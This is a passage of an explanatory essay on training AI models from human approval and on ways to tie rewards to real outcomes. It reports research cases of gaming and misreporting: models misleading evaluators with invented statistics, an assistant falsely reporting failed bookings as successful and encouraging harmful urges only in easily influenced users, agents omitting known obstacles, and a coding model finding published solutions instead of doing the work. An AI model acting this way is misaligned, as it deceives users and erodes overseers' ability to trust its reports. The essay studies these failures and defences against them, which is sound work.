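| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. They put in as much effort as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

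These figures also show that approval becomes less informative after training. If half of all programs are correct and people approve 80% of the correct ones, 73% of approved programs would be correct before training. After training, when people accept wrong programs 47.9% of the time, only 63% would be correct.

Nobody had asked the reading model or the programming model to mislead. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The untrained version also made things up, but its inventions were often irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which its wrong programs often passed.

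Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Both original models were small, with about seven billion parameters. People with more time would probably catch more errors, but many ordinary users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

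### Singling out the people who are easiest to please

The model in that experiment did not know who its evaluators were, so it had to find arguments that worked on people in general. An assistant knows more about the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how an assistant might learn to use that knowledge. They had other language models play the users, partly because it would be unethical to expose real people to the advice that might result.

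In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The assistant started as a version of Meta's Llama 3 with ordinary safety training. The highest rewards often went to behaviour that this training discouraged, and the assistant still learned harmful habits within a few rounds.

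One task was to book flights and other services with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but discouraged them more often, which is subtler and harder to detect.

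In another task, users asked a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made a small share of users easy to influence, so that they approved when the assistant encouraged the urge. The other users preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the assistant learned to encourage them while still giving the others sensible advice.

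Invented rewards of +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval show why such a small group matters.

| What the assistant does | Reward from the 98% | Reward from the 2% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | +1 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Encourages everyone's urges | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Encourages only the 2% | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

An advertiser that must show everyone the same message would choose the sensible one, because encouraging the urge would offend nearly the whole audience. An assistant that can tell the groups apart can treat the 2% differently. Doing so gains it only 0.04, but training can pick up gains that small if it runs for long enough.

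Targeted behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users are easy to influence, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change in the trained models, and none when only 2% of users were easy to influence. The test questions probably lacked the cues that set off the behaviour.

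Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out private reasoning before it replied. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading what the user said. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people find elaborate reasons for what they already want to do. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence for or against an intention to manipulate.

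The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. It shows that training can exploit people who reward harmful replies, but not how many real people reward them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their other tasks was unrealistic. Users in that task who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The booking task depends less on unusual users, since almost anyone would be happier to hear that a flight is booked than that the tool has failed.

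### Competing for an audience

A developer who avoids these methods may lose users to one who doesn't. El and Zou, whose sales experiment appeared earlier, also simulated competition for voters and for readers on social media. In each contest, a language model wrote two messages about the same candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning messages and to predict the comments. They instructed the model to stay truthful.

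Researchers trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, and used another model to check their writing for disinformation. In the second column, 50% would mean training had made no difference to the audience's choices.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Disinformation before training | Disinformation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
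| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The test set had 1,024 candidates and 1,024 news stories. If each model wrote one message about each, Llama's election figures correspond to 52 misleading messages before training and 66 afterwards, a difference that could be chance. Qwen's election result could also be chance, but its increase on social media, from 17 posts to 49, is too large for that. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity doesn't always reduce accuracy.

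Some of the falsehoods were small details that made a message sound more specific. A trained model wrote that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people, but the source article reported at least 78. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention that material. Readers are unlikely to check either claim before choosing a message, and in the experiment they could not.

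### How often approval tracks success

Approval can still be a useful reward. The method that produced the deceptive hand also trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 human choices between clips. People could easily recognize a good backflip, even though a formula for one would have been hard to write, and the clips showed nearly everything that mattered.

Approval training also made language models much more useful. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required the model to rely on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is better evidence than the preferences alone, because the raters were looking for a specific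 fault.

Even in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people's judgments of programs correlated with correctness at 0.49, higher than the 0.31 between smiles and sales in the Realeyes study. Han and colleagues found that hearts were generally associated with helpfulness, and that users gave some hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. OpenAI still considers clicks useful and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

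These correlations describe models before they were trained to win more approval, and that training can weaken the correlations. Hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together across the Meta chatbot's ordinary answers, but the helpfulness score fell when the researchers trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. The effect depends on the strength of the training, as with the over-optimization curves for reward models. With the lower weight on hearts, the helpfulness score fell by about 5%, and nobody noticed repeated farewells.

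How much of the work people can see also matters. Someone who asks for a birthday poem can read all of it before reacting, so an agent that wins her approval has probably done the job. Someone who asks for a 5,000-line program sees only a small part of the result and a summary. As agents take on longer tasks, the part nobody inspects will tend to grow unless people get better ways to check it.

### Obstacles that new models leave out

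In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

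*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the same result from the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. The result concerns "known obstacles", so the models had not simply overlooked them. These obstacles resemble the 12 blurred invoices, which the agent had come across and could have listed.

The practical size of the increase is unclear. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a headline from the technology site The New Stack that Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures", but points out that the headline doesn't name the model used for comparison. A doubling could also mean a rise from 1% to 2% of tasks or from 20% to 40%, and a company that relies on the agent would respond very differently to each.

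Training on the approval of people who see only the final report would be expected to produce these omissions, but the omissions don't prove that approval caused them. Developers also train coding models with automatic tests of the finished program. If these tests ignore the written report, a model gains nothing by mentioning a missing file, so it could develop the same habit without human approval. To separate the two causes, a developer could train otherwise identical models with and without human approval and compare how often each reports the obstacles it met.

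OpenAI now tests for this behaviour, but its launch checks in April 2025 included no test for sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, with tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Such tests may become harder to interpret, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model reports obstacles more faithfully when it detects a test, it will leave out more of them in ordinary work than the test results suggest.

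## Ways to keep people's reactions tied to real results

Tests can reveal when a model leaves out obstacles, but they don't remove the incentive to do so. Advertisers and AI developers can address that incentive by checking results directly, changing when and how people's reactions count, or limiting what the training can do.

### Checking an ad against sales

An advertiser that chose an ad because it made viewers smile can later estimate how much the ad raised sales. According to Think with Google, Google's marketing site, Nielsen Catalina Solutions does this for YouTube campaigns by matching households on location, spending habits, family composition, age and gender.

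Fair matches are hard to find online because platforms show each ad to people they expect to respond to it. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, measured the resulting error using 663 experiments on Facebook. Each experiment randomly selected which users could see the ad, so comparing the groups gave a reliable estimate of its effect. The researchers then ignored the control group and tried to reproduce that estimate by comparing users who had seen the ad with eligible users who hadn't. They adjusted for over 5,000 facts about each user, either by matching similar people or with a more sophisticated machine-learning method.

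| Outcome | Median lift, randomized experiment | Median lift, matching | Median lift, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Both methods greatly exaggerated the effect of the ads. The sales figures in the Realeyes study also came from comparing exposed and unexposed groups, so some of the ads it counted as successes may simply have reached people who already bought the brand. Advertisers can't target people as precisely on television as on Facebook, so the error was probably smaller for television ads.

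Randomized experiments avoid this error but need very large samples. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 of them, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide, so an ad with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30% or earned 70%. The standard deviation of sales per customer is commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, an advertiser would need about 630,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in customer spending.

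Companies can train a model on a limited number of experiments and use it to estimate the effects of other campaigns. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) describes one such model, which Gordon and other researchers built from 2,226 experiments at Meta. On campaigns outside its training data, the model accounted for 88% of the variation in measured effects, compared with 19% for the common practice of crediting a sale to the last ad clicked within seven days. The paper proposes extending the method to individual customers and regularly correcting it with new experiments. The original model can replace some sales experiments, but it uses information available only after a campaign has run, such as the share of people who saw the ad, so companies can't use it to choose between two unreleased ads, as they are supposed to be able to do with facial coding.

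### Checking what an agent did

Developers often have an easier task than advertisers, because they can inspect an agent's work directly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents on requests such as changing a flight, with a language model playing the customer. The test compared the airline's final database with the correct one, so an agent failed if it booked the wrong flight, even if it had pleased the customer.

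Such a check is useful only if the agent can't interfere with it. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, rebuilds each program from the agent's source code. It runs the program under an account that can't read the expected answers or change the reward, and it stops the agent's other processes before calculating the score. If the build fails or some of the tests don't run, the agent gets zero. Some of the official tests are public, so the grader also uses altered versions with answers that the agent has never seen.

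Agents can still pass tests without doing the work. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a coding model to fix bugs and rewarded it for passing tests. The model sometimes searched for the published solution instead of working one out. The team then trained a version with a monitor that reviewed the commands, files and websites the model used and reduced its reward for suspicious shortcuts. During training, another AI agent repeatedly checked samples of the model's work for new tricks and added them to the list of tricks the monitor looked for.

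| Average over three coding benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests by any means | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed after using a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated more. The improvement in the last row may be somewhat overstated, because the same monitor penalized shortcuts in training and identified them in the final evaluation. Any trick the monitor missed would appear in the table as honest work.

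Outcome checks can also be wrong or incomplete. *J-tau* (2026) notes that τ-bench, even after revisions, contains some tasks that are impossible or have no single right answer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 real people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. They found that the database check was "largely orthogonal" to how participants judged the quality of the service. The participants were acting out invented requests, so they may have cared less about the result than real customers would. Still, a customer can get the right flight after a tiresome conversation, and a company has reason to care about both the booking and the conversation.

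### A support agent rewarded for smiles and fixes

A company might therefore reward an AI agent for both the result and the customer's reaction. Suppose the agent takes video calls about faulty internet connections and has time on each call either to repair the fault or to charm the customer. The company can reward it for a smile at the end of the call, for a connection that works the next day, or for both, with each counting for half. The numbers in this example are made up.

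| Average reward | Easy fault, agent repairs | Easy fault, agent charms | Hard fault, agent repairs | Hard fault, agent charms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a smile | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 point for a verified fix | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Half a point for each | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The first two rows also give the chance of a smile and of a fix. The agent does best by charming everyone if it is rewarded for smiles, and by always attempting the repair if it is rewarded for verified fixes. The mix of the two rewards leads it to repair easy faults but charm customers with hard ones, who most need its help.

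Charm wins whenever the weight on smiles is greater than

extra fixes from repairing / (extra fixes from repairing + extra smiles from charming)

For easy faults, this is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.40), or 0.56. For hard faults, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50), or 0.33. A weight of one half lies between the two, so the mix would work for calls about one kind of fault but not the other.

The company could easily miss the problem. If 80% of faults are easy, 65% of all connections will work the next day, compared with 70% if the agent always attempted the repair. Smiles will rise from 48% to 58%. A manager who saw only these averages might think the agent had given up a few repairs for much better service, but customers with hard faults now have a 5% chance of a fix instead of 30%.

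Checking only some calls gives the agent more reason to charm customers. If the company checks one call in five and gives no credit for fixes on the others, the mixed reward is 0.33 for repairing an easy fault and 0.48 for charming the customer. The company can correct this by choosing the calls at random and counting each verified fix five times. It should also reward the agent for correctly sending a technician when it can't repair a fault itself, since otherwise an honest referral would score no higher than a useless call.

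### Asking people after they know the outcome

A customer who smiles at the end of the call may feel differently the next morning if the connection is still down. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots would give better advice if people rated them only after learning the consequences.

In their main task, a shopper needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the shopper had to ask about the features. The researchers scored each decision by its real value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. Someone who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,200 would score 0.8.

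Another language model played the shoppers during training and picked the better of two conversations, making 10,000 choices in total. For one version of the chatbot, it chose right after the conversations, while for the other it was first told whether the product it had bought met its requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second method hindsight simulation, because a model simulates the outcome and no one has to wait for a real purchase.

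Under the standard method, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the shoppers' decisions fell. One small chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average value of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the same chatbot was trained with hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but value was higher, at 0.18.

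Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another chatbot on 200 real people, half of whom used each version.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

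People were about equally satisfied with the two versions at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Although participants chose among invented products and received prewritten replies, the result is still strong evidence that the timing of a question can matter more than its wording.

The method works because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims. A false claim about 8K resolution can change what a shopper expects, but it has no effect on the simulated television. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, the average value was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 with a much larger model. But a consistent bias could still do harm. If the simulator wrongly made expensive products look reliable, training would favour recommending them.

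How long people should wait depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues prove that if people judge the outcome after N periods, the consequences they haven't yet seen can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R/(1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible period, and γ is how much each period counts relative to the one before. Suppose each week is worth between 0 and 1 point and counts 90% as much as the previous week. The limit is then 3.1 points after ten weeks, but only 0.05 after 50. For a television, a few weeks may be enough. For advice on a pension, even a year could be far too short.

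Waiting to ask for a rating also doesn't help if people never discover the outcome. Someone whose agent left 12 invoices out of a spreadsheet may be just as satisfied a month later, unless an accountant has noticed they were missing. The developer would then have to check the work and show people the result before asking for a rating.

### Using complaints to find faults

Reactions can be useful even if they never serve as a reward. A developer can use them to decide where to look for problems, then judge the agent by what they find there. Faces played roughly this role in the EMPATHIC experiment with the simulated taxi.

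Complaints are better than praise for keeping reactions tied to real results. The Qwen Team studied 125,528 records of professional engineers working with a coding assistant, using a language model to classify each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding the messages that opened a task, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people usually move on to the next request when things go well. The classifier was highly confident in 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. Complaints also often show what to fix. In this study, 56.6% concerned faulty execution and 21.1% a misunderstanding of the request.

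The classifier also recorded whether each complaint was fair, because users sometimes reject an answer that did exactly what they asked. This precaution is useful for any company that treats complaints as evidence.

Developers can't safely replace real users with simulated ones here. Zhou and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of language models playing the same customers and found that the models' ratings were too high. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the service by 18% of the scale. The simulated customers were also too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly instead of objecting. Testing with them would therefore miss many faults.

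The Qwen Team later trained its models on the engineers' reactions, and performance on one private benchmark rose by 13.3 percentage points. But it chose not to build a reward model from those reactions because it expected a stronger coding model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Complaints become a target again if a developer trains an agent to avoid them or keeps whichever version receives the fewest. For example, an agent's easiest way to avoid a complaint about a missing file is to not mention the file. A few testers' unease was a better warning than users' clicks before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update it later withdrew.

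### Counting only reactions to the task itself

Smiles seem to help a brand most when they come after the brand has appeared. A similar rule for agents would give credit for a reaction only when the reaction follows progress on the task. This rule is an inference from the ad studies, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents in this form. The robot tutor used a related rule, getting a positive engagement score only when the child answered its question.

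In the support example, the company could count a smile only if the connection works the next day. If smiling doesn't depend on whether the fix worked, the average reward is the chance of a fix multiplied by the chance of a smile. For easy faults, repairing earns 0.40 and charming the customer earns 0.27. For hard faults, repairing earns 0.12 and charming earns 0.05. The agent does best by attempting every repair, which was not true under the half-and-half mix.

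Multiplication doesn't always favour repairs. If charm doubled the chance of a smile and reduced the chance of a fix by only a third, it would still score higher. The agent could also learn to link its charm to the task, for instance by telling its best joke just as the router restarts. Multiplication ensures that a smile counts only when the repair succeeds, but not that the repair caused the smile.

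To test the rule, a developer could train three otherwise identical agents, one rewarded for all smiles, one only for smiles that follow verified progress, and one for verified progress alone. If the third agent did as well as the others on both repairs and later customer satisfaction, the developer would have no reason to film customers.

### Limiting how far training goes

When a reward is imperfect, developers can also reduce the damage by limiting how much training changes the model. They commonly penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as Meta did with its ad-writing model. A support agent could then become somewhat friendlier, but it would lose reward if it began to answer every question with a compliment.

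In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty can stop a model from moving too far, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish real improvement from tricks.

Their curve for reinforcement learning also gives an idea of when to stop. At k times the distance where the true reward peaks, the share of the peak reward that remains is

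k(1 − log k)

using natural logarithms. A developer who stops at half the best distance still gets 85% of the possible gain. One who continues to twice the best distance keeps only 61%, and at about 2.7 times the best distance the gain is gone. Stopping too early is therefore the cheaper mistake, at least where this curve applies.

Finding the peak requires a measure that the training doesn't use. In the Qwen Team's run without a monitor, the share of tests passed stayed high late in training, while the share passed without detected shortcuts fell sharply. The team could have used the monitor's count, but not the test results, to decide when to stop. For a support agent trained on smiles, next-day checks of the connection could serve the same purpose.

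Developers still need to stop optimizing against a measure at some point, even after they block one known way to game it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

A limit on average change can also miss rare but serious changes. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour while barely affecting its measured distance from the original model. For example, if an assistant gives harmful advice only to the 2% of users who welcome it and behaves normally with everyone else, its average distance could remain small.

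### Removing the incentive to change people

The methods so far mostly try to make the reward more accurate. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to remove an agent's incentive to influence certain things, such as a person's preferences. They focus on things that are easy to manipulate and for which a good outcome is hard to define. For example, a company may not know which political views its users should have, but it can still decide that its software should not be rewarded for changing them.

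This method calculates the reward as if the agent's actions had no effect on something the designer wants to protect, such as a person's mood. The designer chooses a default behaviour, such as following a standard script, and estimates what the person's mood would be under it. The agent's actions then earn the reward they would bring if the mood were the same as under the default. Suppose a customer's satisfaction would be 4 out of 10 under the standard script, charm would raise it to 8 by improving her mood, and a repair would raise it to 7 by restoring her connection. Charm would earn the higher ordinary reward. Under this method, charm earns only 4 because the calculation holds her mood at its default, while the repair still earns 7.

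The researchers illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1. The short path would bring 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the new objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it will take the short path, because the objective removes the incentive to cause the fall but not the ability to respond to it. (It also gives the agent no reason to help the person out.)

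The method has two serious problems. First, the designer needs a good model of cause and effect, because when actions have effects over many steps, experiments alone generally can't show how much of a reward came through a person's mood. Second, an agent can change people even without an incentive to. When Farquhar and colleagues simulated a service that recommends articles, their method slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them.

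In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalize a recommender for shifting users' preferences. The recommender earns reward for items that users find engaging at the time. It also earns reward if the same items would have suited the users' original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A service that made a casual football fan watch nothing but football would score well on the fan's new preferences but poorly on the other two.

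They tested this on simulated users whose preferences a recommender could change to make them more predictable, and so easier to engage. The table gives the total reward under each standard.

| How well the items suited | Rewarded for engagement only | Rewarded by all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

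The new reward reduced engagement by about 30% but kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. A company can't observe preferences directly and has to infer them from past choices. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on simulations from a model that inferred preferences this way. But they had designed the simulated users so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating them, and had assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. Real users may be harder to manipulate and to model.

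Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can count harmless changes against a recommender. A listener who discovers jazz through a recommendation has moved away from her original preferences, but she may be glad of the change. The problem is greater for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people. The penalty would reduce a tutor's reward for making a child enjoy reading unless the tutor's designers had decided in advance that this change was welcome.
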